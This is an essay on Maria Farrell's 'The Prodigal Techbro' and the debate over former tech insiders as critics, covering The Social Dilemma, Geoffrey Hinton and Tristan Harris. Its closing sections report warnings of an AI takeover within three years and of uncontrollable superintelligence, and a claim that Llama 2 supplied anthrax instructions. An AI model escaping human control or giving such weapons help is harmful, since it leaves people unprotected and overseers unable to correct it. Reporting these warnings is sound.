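# Maria Farrell's essay "The Prodigal Techbro" and the debate over former insiders as critics of technology and AI

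## What the essay argued in March 2020

"The Prodigal Techbro" is a short polemical essay by the Irish writer Maria Farrell, published in the online magazine The Conversationalist on 5 March 2020. It is about the former technology executive who denounces his old industry and whom newspapers, think tanks and conference organisers soon accept as an authority on reforming it. Farrell calls him the prodigal techbro. He is one kind of former insider, a group that includes anyone who worked for or invested in a technology company and now criticises it in public. Farrell objects that he gets attention, money and standing that never reached the activists, lawyers, scholars and employees who raised the same problems years earlier, when few people wanted to hear about them. Other writers later made similar complaints about a Netflix documentary and about warnings over AI.

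*Maria Farrell*, a profile by her literary agency, Greene & Heaton, lists twenty years in technology policy, with posts at the World Bank, at ICANN (the body that coordinates the internet's domain names) and at two business associations, the International Chamber of Commerce and the Confederation of British Industry. Farrell taught cybersecurity policy at Oxford from 2014 to 2018. She is a former director of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, and writes for the group blog Crooked Timber. In the essay she places herself on "the non-profit side of tech", as someone insiders approach when they want to change sides.

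### The tech backlash and the critics of 2018

Public opinion had turned against the large technology companies about three years before the essay appeared. Dublin Review of Books' *The Hive Mind* (2018) remarked that even The Economist, a defender of free markets, had run critical articles in 2017 under headings such as "Global Tech-Lash". Some of the loudest regret came from people who had built the products, and The Ringer (2018) named several. Leah Pearlman, who co-created Facebook's Like button, feared she had helped create a dystopia of shallow metrics. Tony Fadell, a designer of the first iPhone, believed device addiction was harming children. Tristan Harris, once Google's "design ethicist", had become the face of the backlash. In February 2018 Harris and other former employees of Google and Facebook launched the Center for Humane Technology. According to Scientific American's *Tech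 Dealers Now Trying to Save the Tech "Addicts" They've Created*, the group wanted companies to make products that benefit society instead of manipulating people for profit.

Objections came within days. Audrey Watters's *The Regret Industry* (2018) looked at confessions from educational technology as well as at Harris. One of her cases was Paul France, a former employee of the school start-up AltSchool, who had announced that personalised learning did not need technology. Watters objected that he wrote as though he had discovered this. She argued that people like him skip the history of the idea and the scholars who had already criticised it, so they can tell themselves that nobody could have known, and then ask the public to trust their new opinion as it trusted the old one. She ended by asking why people should not trust those who had seen through the product all along.

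Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made a different argument in "Why Silicon Valley Can't Fix Itself", which The Guardian published the same year. According to *Cyborg Discourse is Useless*, a partly hostile response on the technology blog The Frailest Thing, they argued that the Center for Humane Technology concentrates on how individuals use their devices and how engineers design them, and so ignores who owns the platforms. They also argued that companies can adopt "humane" design, soothe public anger with small changes and come out stronger. The blogger thought this almost certainly right, but rejected the article's more philosophical half, which denied that anyone can judge technology against a stable human nature.

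In 2018 the blog LibrarianShipwreck, where the historian Zachary Loeb writes, published "Be Wary of Silicon Valley's Guilty Conscience." Futures Garden's anonymous primer, *Center for Humane Technology*, lists it among the early criticisms of the group. Loeb was still critical two years later, writing in *Flamethrowers and Fire Extinguishers* that the Center's aim at its launch had more to do with repairing Silicon Valley's image than with changing its technology.

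Much of Farrell's complaint was therefore already in print by 2020. She contributed the name, the parable and an argument about incentives. *The Prodigal Tech Bro* (2020), a post signed "Maria", announced the essay on Crooked Timber. In a comment under the post, she said the idea had come to her in January, after many years of watching insiders and outsiders in technology.

### The parable and the argument

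In the Gospel of Luke, the younger of two sons asks for his inheritance early, goes abroad and wastes it. When a famine comes, he takes work feeding pigs, goes hungry, and realises that his father's hired men eat better than he does. He decides to go home, confess and ask for a servant's place. His father runs out to meet him, cuts the confession short and has the fattened calf killed for a feast. The elder son, who has worked on the farm throughout, complains that he never got even a young goat to share with his friends. The father answers that the younger son was dead and is alive again, was lost and is found.

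Farrell begins with a senior executive who was about to leave a marketing firm and wrote to ask if she could introduce him to digital rights activists, because he wanted to "give back". They had coffee, she liked him, and she made the introductions. She justified this on the grounds that it is nice to be nice and that movements consist of people who start far apart and converge. She then tells the parable of the prodigal son, at first leaving out the son's time among the pigs. She says the story is touching and carries "a massive payload of moral hazard".

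Farrell then names the men she has in mind. Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook, had testified to Congress about the company's near-silence over Russian disinformation in the 2016 election. Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, ran the Center for Humane Technology. James Williams, who had also worked at Google, had written a book about attention, and Farrell had spoken at its launch. She says she is glad of McNamee's testimony and thrilled by Harris's work, but she wishes the exhausted activists who never took money from Google or Facebook could have a quarter of the same attention.

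She names six such people, whom she found in half an hour by going through her contacts:

- Nighat Dad runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan, which defends free expression and privacy online for women, minorities and dissidents.
- Gus Hosein runs Privacy International in Britain and has worked on technology and human rights for more than twenty years.
- Bianca Wylie founded the volunteer-run Open Data Institute Toronto and helped to slow down the "smart city" district that Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned there.
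- Aral Balkan runs the Small Technology Foundation and attacks rights organisations that accept sponsorship from the companies they criticise.
- hvale vale works in the western Balkans on women's rights, sexual rights and a feminist internet.
- Robin Gross, a Californian intellectual property lawyer, has spent decades opposing ever-wider copyright.

After a long passage on one former Google executive, Farrell returns to the parable, in which the son is reduced to tending pigs. By the time he comes home, he has hit bottom and accepted a complete loss of status. In modern versions, she argues, he goes straight from working inside the company to being a moral guide, without admitting that he was wrong and that people were hurt. He keeps his connections and reputation and uses them in a new sector, much as a founder would to raise money for another start-up.

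Farrell closes by telling the prodigal techbro to read the existing research in his own time, join the organisations already doing the work, and sit at the back and listen. He should use his network to promote activists, especially women and people of colour, and pass his invitations on to them. If he is doing it for the next stage of his career, to explain away his CV, or even to "give back", she writes, he is doing it wrong. He should be making amends for having taken too much. These instructions, along with the admission of harm and the loss of status that she draws from the parable, are her conditions for a returning insider. She also criticises herself, and says that in future her coffees and introductions should go to activists who would never presume to ask.

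### Ross LaJeunesse

The former Google executive is Ross LaJeunesse, the company's head of international relations and for several years its chief lobbyist in Asia. He left in 2019 and went public in January 2020, while seeking the Democratic nomination for a Senate seat in Maine. He opened his account by saying that Google's motto used to be "Don't be evil" and that things had changed. Farrell denies that they had, and argues that Google had only begun to treat some insiders the way it already treated outsiders. She writes that the company had been avoiding tax, mistreating women at work and disregarding privacy for years by the time he joined in 2008, and that he stayed through antitrust fines, wage fixing and the misuse of health data.

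His own words support Farrell's argument because they hardly amount to a confession. "I didn't change. Google changed," he told the Washington Post, in a report that the NZ Herald also carried. The Daily Beast reported that he blamed senior figures, including the finance chief Ruth Porat and the former head of Google Cloud, Diane Greene, for failing to live up to the motto.

His conduct fits her type less well. Tiku (2020) reported in the Washington Post article *A top Google exec pushed the company to commit to human rights* that Google gave him the job of carrying out its human rights plan in China after it decided in 2010 to stop censoring search results there. He later designed a company-wide human rights programme and began to lobby for it internally in 2017. He alleges that Google pushed him out because of it. City AM's *'Don't be evil'* (2020) quotes him as saying that standing up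 for colleagues and for human rights "had cost me my career". Farrell mentions the censored search engine and the discrimination among his reasons for leaving, but not the programme or the alleged dismissal. If his account is accurate, he dissented inside Google for about two years and lost his job for it, rather than converting suddenly and leaving comfortably.

LaJeunesse did not get much of a welcome either. Farrell calls his post a "train wreck" and notes that many of the comments under it were critical. On 26 March 2020, three weeks after her essay appeared, he left the race. Bangor Daily News' *Former Google executive ends Democratic primary run for Maine U.S. Senate seat* (2020) reported that he cited the coronavirus, which had made it hard to meet voters. He saw "no longer a path to victory", according to the Associated Press' *Democrat LaJeunesse drops bid to unseat GOP Sen. Collins*,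 and endorsed Sara Gideon, speaker of the Maine House. Because his campaign ended in the first weeks of a pandemic, it is weak evidence of how voters rate repentant executives, but he is still an awkward main example for an essay about how easily such people are welcomed.

### Five claims and their support

Farrell runs several complaints together, and a reader can accept some of them without the others.

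Farrell claims that attention goes to the wrong people. She supports this with examples of four insiders who had hearings, books or campaigns, and six activists, all from her own contacts. She does not count articles, invitations or grants. At least one of the activists was not obscure, since Farrell quotes a description of Wylie as the "Jane Jacobs of the Smart Cities Age", and the version of the essay in The Conversationalist links the phrase to an interview on the news site CityLab. Still, few people who followed the subject in 2020 would have disputed that Harris was far better known than Hosein. It is harder to establish whether the insiders' fame comes at the activists' expense. One commenter on Crooked Timber doubted it. Stories of betrayal attract readers, the commenter wrote, while "lifelong critic criticises again" does not, so if Harris were silent, editors might still not offer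 the space to Hosein.

Farrell's claim that easy forgiveness creates a moral hazard by rewarding bad behaviour rests on a rhetorical question: why would anyone do right from the beginning when they can take the money first and repent later? She names nobody who reasoned this way. LaJeunesse could hardly have done so in 2008, when there was no backlash in sight and no reward for repenting. The incentive can only influence people who expect it, so the worry is more plausible for someone joining a technology company after 2018 than for anyone in her essay.

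Farrell's only real evidence that the insiders lack remorse is LaJeunesse's post, which does support her claim. She quotes nothing from McNamee, Harris or Williams on this point. Two years earlier, The Ringer had found plenty of regret among insiders. But Farrell wants something more specific than regret, an admission that the speaker's own work harmed particular people. Watters had made much the same distinction when she wrote that these statements were confessions more than apologies. Testing the claim would mean searching the insiders' testimony and books for such admissions, which Farrell does not do.

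The fourth claim, that insiders narrow the range of remedies, may matter most for policy, but the essay only asserts it. Farrell writes a monologue for an imaginary techbro who wants engineers back in charge and a government that does just enough to adjust the incentives. The monologue includes no actual proposal. Criticism from 2018 offered better evidence. Watters quoted Maya Ganesh's objection that the word "addiction" turns a political problem into one of individual attention and salvation, and Tarnoff and Weigel had shown what a reform programme leaves out when it stops at design. But this evidence was mixed too. The magazine In These Times, which also called the problem structural, reported that the Center planned to lobby Congress to put pressure on Apple and Samsung. That remedy is narrow, but it goes beyond asking phone users for self-control.

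Last, Farrell claims in a parenthesis that women and people of colour rarely get even a first chance in Silicon Valley, let alone several reinventions. She gives no hiring figures or examples. She also says of the prodigal techbros that "they are all guys". That is true of the four she names, but it was false of regretful insiders in general, since Pearlman is a woman. However, Pearlman did not acquire anything like Harris's position, and that difference is arguably closer to Farrell's point.

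### Moral hazard with invented numbers

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, is an incentive to behave badly because someone else bears the loss, as when a fully insured driver parks carelessly. In Farrell's version, the prospect of forgiveness serves as the insurance. A small calculation can show when her argument about incentives holds. The numbers below are all invented and combine pay, standing and peace of mind over ten years for a worker deciding whether to join a harmful company.

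| Choice | First five years | Next five years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the job and criticise from the start | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Join and stay silent | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Join, then convert to an easy welcome | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Join, then convert and pay a penalty of 25 | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If the public readily welcomes late converts, the worker does best by taking the job and repenting later, which scores 75 points against 60 for early dissent. This is the hazard Farrell describes. If the public becomes harsher and a late convert loses 25 points in fees, invitations and respect, taking the job and repenting later scores only 50. Early dissent is then the best choice, and the worker turns the job down.

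A colleague who joined five years ago keeps his 40 points whatever he does, so only the next five years affect his choice. Without the penalty, he would gain 35 points by leaving and speaking out and 15 by staying and keeping quiet, so he would leave. The penalty that kept the newcomer from joining also cuts his gain from leaving to 10, so he stays and the public never learns what he knows.

A milder penalty can avoid this. With a penalty of 18 points, a newcomer who joins and later converts gets 57, less than the 60 for early dissent, while an insider who leaves gets 17, more than the 15 for staying silent. In this example, any penalty between 15 and 20 deters the newcomer and still lets the insider leave. But that range exists only because a whole career of silence, at 55, is worth less than early dissent. If the company pays better and the silent second half is worth 25, silence totals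 65, and the newcomer joins however harshly the public treats converts, since she can always say nothing. A penalty above 10 then has no effect except to keep insiders from leaving.

The second version probably describes a large technology company better. Farrell calls the activist who goes unrewarded "all but unemployable", and such a large gap between the two careers would draw people into the company whether or not they were forgiven at the end. If so, raising the rewards for early dissent, with jobs, grants and legal protection, would do more than lowering the rewards for late conversion. Her wish to move attention and money to the activists is consistent with that approach, and would still make sense even if the moral hazard argument fails.

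### Whether Farrell's conditions resolve the tension

Farrell acknowledges part of the difficulty when she writes that everyone needs second chances, and that even those who do not need one should want other people to have "a reason to do better". Her conditions would allow former insiders to join the critics but require something of them in return.

Farrell's conditions have one clear advantage over a general penalty, because they take more from some people than from others. Suppose that, of the 35 points an easy convert collects, 18 are fees and prestige and 17 are a clear conscience and useful work. Someone who meets the conditions gives up the 18 and keeps the 17, which is still more than the 15 for staying silent. Someone who cares mainly about prestige no longer has a reason to leave. The conditions thus separate the sincere from the ambitious, and Farrell would presumably not mind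 losing the ambitious as conference speakers. But their knowledge could be lost too, since a vain and calculating former executive can still have seen the internal documents. McNamee's testimony, which she welcomes, would have been as useful to Congress if he had given it for the sake of his next book.

Farrell's instructions also conflict. An insider who has accepted a complete loss of status has no invitations to pass on, yet she advises him to use his privilege and surviving network on behalf of activists. The two can be reconciled if he chooses the loss, keeping his contacts but declining the limelight. That is a coherent request, though milder than the prodigal son's fall to the pigsty. Farrell observes that some of Google's hundred thousand employees have far more power than others, but her conditions do not distinguish by rank. A junior engineer with debts and a non-disclosure agreement,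 asked to expect no career benefit from speaking, may reasonably decide to keep quiet.

It is unclear who would apply Farrell's conditions. Editors, funders, publishers and conference organisers hand out the attention she objects to, but she addresses her instructions to the men who receive it. An ambitious convert can ignore them without consequence as long as the invitations keep coming. Farrell is the only gatekeeper in the essay who promises to behave differently, in how she uses her contact book.

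## Reception in 2020: a Netflix documentary and the first objections

On 9 September 2020, six months after the essay appeared, Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary by Jeff Orlowski that gave former insiders a much larger audience. The film mixes interviews, mostly with people who had worked for technology companies, with acted scenes about a family absorbed in its phones. *A More Expansive Role for Digital Humanists* (Liddell, 2020) summarises its premise as the claim that social media platforms in their present form endanger their users and, at scale, entire countries. Loeb considered Harris the central character, so far as the film has one.

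Farrell's essay began to circulate again the same month. Chris Aldrich, an engineer and blogger, annotated it on 14 September in BoffoSocko's *Read The Prodigal Techbro* (2020), and nine days later Farrell wrote that it was "doing the rounds again". The film may have prompted the renewed interest, since the dates fit and Farrell went straight on to discuss it, but she did not say that it was the cause.

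### Farrell's response to the film

In her Crooked Timber post of 23 September, *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), Farrell accuses the film of the same fault as the executives in her essay: putting the people who made the mess at the centre of the conversation about clearing it up. She argues that this crowds out those whom the platforms harmed and those who wrecked their careers by speaking early, and that it limits the remedies to the very weak ones that insiders favour. She compares Harris and his colleagues to a poacher who, instead of turning gamekeeper, suggests that somebody might one day think about hiring a few more gamekeepers. She had repeatedly wished these men well in March, but in this post she swears at length and explains that she is tired of a professional world in which such men use politeness to make everyone else pretend that nothing smells.

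The Center for Humane Technology had emailed her the week before to say that its team was "humbled and in awe" at the film's reception and to encourage her to use a discussion guide or hold a viewing party with friends. The message reads like a mass email. Neither Harris nor the Center seems to have responded publicly to her essay.

Much of the post explains Farrell's method. She was planning a book on how people use stories to imagine the future, and she describes "The Prodigal Techbro" as a trial run. She chose a parable that most readers know, Christian or not. She argues that the half-remembered version already helps public figures, because everyone recognises the man who was lost and is found and quickly redeems him. Putting the son's time in the pigsty back into the story exposes the missing step, she writes, and readers "can't unsee" the gap afterwards.

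She was confident that this had worked, citing comments along the lines of "now I see it and can articulate what bugged me". Jim Nielsen had a similar reaction in August 2025, when he linked to The Conversationalist essay on his notes site and wrote that Farrell had captured a feeling he had wrestled with. But these readers were already bothered. Their reactions show that the parable gave a name to an existing irritation, which is useful to a movement, but they are little evidence of whether it changed the mind of anyone who admired Harris. Farrell had also wanted such stories to point to what people should do next, and the comments she describes do not show whether the parable did so.

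### A critic from the other direction

Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology blog Techdirt, also thought the film had chosen the wrong messengers. In *The Social Dilemma Manipulates You With Misinformation*, published there that September, he guessed that Harris took up about a third of the screen time. The former executive with the next largest share, Tim Kendall, had worked at Facebook and Pinterest. By then he was running a company that helps people limit their phone use, which gave him a commercial reason to stress addiction. Masnick complained that the film ignored the many activists and experts who had been working on real solutions, "frequently not white male former tech bros in t-shirts". He does not mention Farrell.

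Masnick's main objection, though, was that the film exaggerates. Its acted scenes show the recommendation algorithm as three men at a control panel steering a teenage boy, and suggest that social media can radicalise an ordinary teenager within a week or two. Masnick likened this to old anti-drug propaganda. He also pointed out that Harris was wrong to claim nobody had worried about the bicycle, which had caused a considerable moral panic. He found it odd that a Netflix film attacked recommendation algorithms without mentioning that Netflix had once offered a million-dollar prize for a better one.

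Masnick and Farrell therefore agree about the film's casting but little else. Farrell thinks the insiders understate the problem, while Masnick thinks they inflate it. He is just as scornful of Shoshana Zuboff, the Harvard professor who coined the term "surveillance capitalism." She did not come from the industry, so her appearance shows that the film did not exclude outside critics altogether. To rebut her, Masnick relies on Antonio García Martínez, whose credential is that he worked on advertising at Facebook and "was there" when it happened. Masnick thus uses one former insider's testimony to correct the others', which is a fair argument for keeping insiders in the debate.

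Pixel Envy (2020), another technology blog, quoted Masnick with approval on 29 September but said the film was close enough to the truth to make some Facebook and YouTube users think twice. Forum users were similarly divided in MetaFilter's *Remorseful Tech Insiders R US* (2020), a thread prompted by an essay on LibrarianShipwreck. One remarked on how many of the rich men in the film had found remorse after cashing out their share options. Another agreed with the criticisms but was grateful for the film because it had led to very good conversations with children of 14 and 11. If the film reached people whom no digital rights group had reached, the insiders' fame did some good that the activists could not have done.

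### How far the essay travelled

Farrell called her success "mildly viral", which may overstate it. Most of the traceable responses are personal blogs and forum posts. Nicolas Hoizey linked to The Conversationalist piece on 12 October and got one repost and a like from Farrell. Aldrich wrote "amen" beside her plea for the exhausted activists but questioned her inclusion of Aral Balkan, a former professional iPhone app developer who seemed to him closer to a counterexample.

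Writers sometimes used Farrell's phrase without her argument. In October the Irish Rover (2020), a student newspaper at the University of Notre Dame, praised the film's reformed executives for their authoritative voice and called them "Prodigal Tech Bros", crediting the words to "one author". The article used the phrase as a compliment and compared the executives to Dr Frankenstein fleeing the laboratory to warn the world. Farrell had used the parable to challenge this flattering view of reformed insiders.

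Scholars seem to have taken little notice, but some reviewers of the film made related complaints. Aiken (2020), in *The Social Diatribe*, a review for the magazine of the British Psychological Society, observed that the alarm came about a decade too late for people who had long worked in the field. Menick (2020), in the art magazine Frieze, proposed calling the genre "A Nerd's Progress", after Hogarth's series of pictures about a rake's ruin, and noted that the modern hero ends up on a TED stage.

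Farrell's longest interview came in December, when Nikola Danaylov spoke with her for two and a half hours on his podcast. *Maria Farrell on Technology, Ethics, Stories and the Prodigal Techbro* (Danaylov, 2020) lists the essay as one of more than a dozen topics, along with Danaylov's earlier interview with Harris. Farrell also discussed power in technology advocacy and what she calls a "duty of hope" on Burning Platforms, a podcast from the think tank Per Capita.

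### Objections to the parable

The sharpest criticism came from readers of Crooked Timber, and much of it concerned the Bible. One commenter, steven t johnson, pointed out that the resentful brother in the parable is wrong. Jesus tells the story to people who begrudge sinners forgiveness, but Farrell uses it to justify their resentment. Another commenter, Gregory Sanders, replied by citing Amy-Jill Levine, a New Testament scholar who argues that parables cannot easily be reduced to a single point. Farrell said she had assumed parables survive because each generation can read them differently, but she accepted the reminder about their original purpose.

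Farrell had a better answer to the charge that she misread the parable. In The Conversationalist (2020), she grants that the father's welcome suits a religion but calls it "a lousy way to run everything else", which shows that she knows what the parable teaches and rejects it for public life. But this answer also means that the parable can't support her demand for contrition, though it illustrates that demand very well. In Luke, the father runs to his son before the young man has said a word, so the remorse she wants to restore is not what earns him the feast.

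Phil, another commenter, objected that the son does not resemble a technology executive, since he only squandered money his father had given him and harmed no one but himself and his family. This is true, but it makes Farrell's demand look modest. If a man who wasted his own inheritance thinks himself fit only to be a servant, someone whose products hurt strangers should be at least as humble. Phil also recalled Rudyard Kipling's version of the story, in which the family keeps looking askance at the returned son until he gives up and goes back to the pigs. A movement that treats its converts this way will probably lose some of them.

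A larger mismatch is that the prodigal son comes home penniless, while the executive still has his shares. A commenter named PatinIowa came close to identifying this, recalling a rule from a Catholic childhood that anyone who profits from a sin and keeps the profit has not repented. Farrell's conditions do not mention giving up the money, so a man could meet all of them and still be unrepentant by that rule.

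Ray Davis offered her a friendlier reading. When the elder son complains, the father tells him that "all that I have" is his. Davis argued that the corporate version omits this, since nobody hands the estate to the people who did the right thing and suffered for it. If they did receive it, he would not object to a party for the returning son. This is the most useful of the replies, because it moves the question from how harshly to treat the convert to what the long-standing critics should receive. It also strengthens the elder son's grievance, since the younger has already taken his share of the property and the fattened calf arguably comes out of his brother's. The reading is weaker when applied to technology criticism, where no single person can make the father's promise. Funders, editors and film-makers each control a small part of the resources, and none of them has promised it to anyone.

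The commenter Kiwanda objected to Farrell's category, arguing under her March post that her four examples had little in common apart from being men with some connection to the industry. Harris, for instance, had co-founded a start-up that Google bought, while Williams had worked on advertising. Kiwanda added that Farrell had no evidence that any of them regarded attention as a birthright. The point about evidence is sound, but the variety of careers matters less, since Farrell defines her type by what happens after a man leaves. In September Kiwanda went further and accused her of justifying hatred on grounds of sex and colour. Another commenter asked Kiwanda for the passage and quoted Farrell's description of the men as "generally thoughtful and well-meaning".

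### Do converts gain special authority?

Farrell assumes that the conversion story helps turn these men into authorities. Several commenters thought their success explained it better. MisterMr compared success to "mana", a general magical power, because the public sees that a man built something famous and assumes he can also fix society. By this reasoning, an unrepentant founder would command the same deference. Chetan Murthy, who had worked hands-on with technology since 1984 and helped debug Twitter in 2008, admitted that the social effects of social media had blindsided him, which suggests that technical skill does little to help people foresee them. However, the commenter Ebenezer Scrooge defended some defectors, citing Milovan Djilas, the Yugoslav communist whose later critique of communism was subtler and better informed than anything from the right.

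Some experimental evidence exists on converts, though none of it concerns technology executives. In spring 2017 Lyons, Hasell and colleagues ran an experiment for *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* using videos of Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had helped lead the opposition to genetically modified crops and announced in 2013 that he had been wrong. They randomly assigned 727 American adults to watch one of three videos. In the first, Lynas spent ninety seconds on the benefits of the crops. In the second, which was about as long, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his present view. In the third, which ran just over three minutes, he also explained how he had come to see his former movement as anti-scientific.

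Both conversion videos made Lynas's arguments seem stronger, by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, which in turn made attitudes to the crops more favourable. They did not make him seem significantly more credible. The longer explanation worked no better than the short one. Lyons and colleagues suggest that an audience examines a speaker's reasons more closely when he contradicts his former views. *Can a Critic Who Becomes a Believer Sway Others?*, a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, the institution behind the study, also stresses that the videos improved perceptions of the argument rather than of Lynas.

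If that result held for technology insiders, it would count against the idea that repentance confers personal authority. But the study has three weaknesses. The coefficients imply an overall shift in attitudes of only about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The scale for argument strength includes an item on whether the argument made viewers feel confident about the crops, which is very close to the attitude that argument strength is supposed to explain. And 54 per cent of those who saw the plain advocacy video also said that Lynas had changed his mind, although he did not say so in it. Many people in the comparison group therefore believed they were watching a convert too, which would help to hide any effect on his credibility.

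The bigger problem for Farrell's purposes is that everyone watched the same speaker, Lynas, whereas she compares a convert with someone who was right from the start. An older experiment comes closer to her comparison. According to Lyons and colleagues, Levine and Valle found in 1975 that audiences rated a reformed alcoholic more favourably as a speaker against drink than a lifelong teetotaller. Farrell would predict this result, but reformed alcoholics, unlike most former Google employees, have usually suffered for their past behaviour.

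Lynas also moved in the opposite direction from Harris, from campaigning against an industry's product to defending it, and only 8 per cent of the participants said they knew a lot about his subject. An experiment of this kind also cannot show who gets attention in the first place, because the researchers chose the speaker and put him in front of the audience. Farrell wants editors and documentary-makers to make that choice differently.

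## Complaints about AI warnings from 2023: Geoffrey Hinton and Tristan Harris

On 1 May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google to speak about the dangers of the technology. He had spent years in academia before Google bought his company for $44 million in 2013 and hired him. Fortune (2023) reported that he regretted his life's work because he could not see how to keep "bad actors" from misusing it. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it otherwise.

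Hinton's larger fear, which was new to him, was existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, Thalen quotes him admitting that "a few people" had long believed machines could become smarter than humans, while he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more.

Hinton did not denounce Google when he left. The New York Times implied that he had resigned in order to criticise the company, and he corrected it the same day in a post that Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023) reproduces. He wrote that he had left so that he could speak without considering the effect on Google, and that Google "has acted very responsibly". He therefore never quite matched Farrell's description of the prodigal techbro, who turns on his old industry.

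### Objections from former colleagues

Google had forced out Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics research, in 2020. She had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of large language models, the kind of system that later powered ChatGPT. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethics team, in 2021.

Mitchell told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune on 3 May 2023, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off".

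The day before, Jake Tapper had asked Hinton on CNN (2023) whether he wished he had stood behind whistleblowers such as Gebru. Hinton replied that their concerns were "rather different" from his, that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that theirs "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He did not say whether he wished he had supported Gebru.

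Meredith Whittaker answered Hinton that week. She had organised Google employees against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for American military drones. She left in 2019; she says Google pushed her out, while Google says she chose to go. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" by a man who had shown no solidarity when others took real risks. She agreed that speaking up after leaving is easier "if personal ease is your metric", but thought it less effective than workers collectively refusing to do the work.

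These objections combine the complaint that Hinton should have warned about AI sooner with the complaint that he should have defended his colleagues. The first is unfair as far as a machine takeover goes, since he did not yet believe in it. The second doesn't depend on which risk is more serious. Whittaker argued that people can only raise concerns effectively if they are safe, so anyone who keeps quiet while a company retaliates is tacitly endorsing the retaliation. Hinton's comparison of the two sets of concerns doesn't answer this argument, because he could have thought Gebru's worries minor and still objected to her dismissal.

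Whittaker's evidence is weaker on other points. She left Google before Gebru did, so she can speak first-hand about the Maven protests, but Mitchell's complaint is stronger evidence about 2020. Neither could know what Hinton may have said in private. Whittaker also speculated that he feared superintelligence because it would threaten the power and business interests of men like him. But his warnings hardly helped his own investment in the AI company Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, told the Associated Press that this kind of fearmongering was "detached from the reality" and harmful to policy.

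An opinion article in West Hawaii Today (2023) criticized Hinton for saying too little. He had told CNN that he wanted to "blow the whistle", but the article argued that a whistleblower would reveal what was happening inside Google, as Gebru had done.

Much of this criticism matches Farrell's, although none of these critics appears to have cited her essay. Farrell, however, contrasted her insiders with activists who had never taken money from Google or Facebook. By that test, Gebru, Mitchell and Whittaker belong with Hinton, because all three had drawn Google salaries. They differ from him in when they spoke out and what happened to them as a result. Whittaker made this point on Twitter when she wrote that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and suffered retaliation for it.

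Who counts as early also depends on the danger in question. Gebru and Mitchell preceded Hinton on discrimination and surveillance. The "few people" he mentioned could make the elder brother's complaint just as fairly, since they preceded him on loss of control.

### Hinton's position in November 2026

In 2023 Hinton told CNN that technology companies were best placed to work out how to control AI. Farrell had mocked a similar attitude in her imaginary techbro, who wants engineers back in charge, although Hinton also hoped for an agreement between the United States and China. He has since become more critical of the companies. Rogelberg (2026) reported in March 2026, in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, that Hinton thought they were concentrating on short-term profits.

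Hinton's fear of losing control of AI has grown. In November he hosted three evenings of lectures in Toronto by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Wells (2026) recounts in *Driverless* that Christiano opened by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. He also talks about dangers other than extinction. Sina's *"AI教父"最新警告* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview he gave the Guardian that month, has a headline about AI tearing society apart.

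Hinton did not lose the status that Farrell asks returning insiders to give up, and in 2024 he received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The award recognised his earlier research, so it is poor evidence that the public rewards repentance. Paris Marx, who writes the newsletter Disconnect, responded to the award by calling Hinton's view of AI "very unhelpful" for dealing with harms to workers and the wider society.

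### Harris from *The AI Dilemma* to *The AI Doc*

Harris had turned to AI a few weeks before Hinton left Google. In March 2023 he and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, first gave a talk called *The AI Dilemma*, whose title recalls the Netflix film. The center lists a 67-minute video of the talk, dated 5 April, and a New York Times opinion article headed "If We Don't Master A.I., It Will Master Us".

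Harris had less to repent of when he turned to AI. Futures Garden records that he worked on email products at Google and circulated an internal presentation in 2013 asking the company to respect its users' attention. His standing on AI came largely from his earlier campaign about social media. In *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), the host of The Great Simplification introduced him by saying that his focus on social media had "paved the way" for these higher-stakes discussions. His standing looks more like the "mana" of success that one of Farrell's commenters described than a reward for contrition.

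That standing gave Harris access to powerful people, and Futures Garden gives examples of how he used it. At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, he said that Meta's Llama 2 model had given his engineers instructions for making anthrax as a weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such a guide through Google, and people reportedly laughed. Harris also often said that half of AI researchers consider the risk of extinction realistic. The survey behind this claim had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17 per cent, and by one critic's count only 81 of them put the probability at ten per cent or more. Futures Garden does not say how many people answered that question, so it is unclear what share the 81 represent.

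Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Digital Content Next's speaker biography, *Tristan Harris*, presents it as his most recent appearance. The cast was much broader than that of *The Social Dilemma* and included Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, the researcher Deborah Raji and the journalist Karen Hao, all critics of AI's present harms. Other interviewees included people worried about extinction, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Daniel Kokotajlo, along with heads of AI companies and enthusiasts for faster development.

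By interviewing long-standing critics, the film partly addresses Farrell's complaint that such films leave them out. It does less to address her complaint about who stands at the centre. According to Futures Garden, Harris mediates between the camps, and the film ends with a code that directs viewers to his organisation's campaign. This lets him frame the discussion, which matters more than being interviewed. Still, the film shows that critics can be included even when an insider is prominent.

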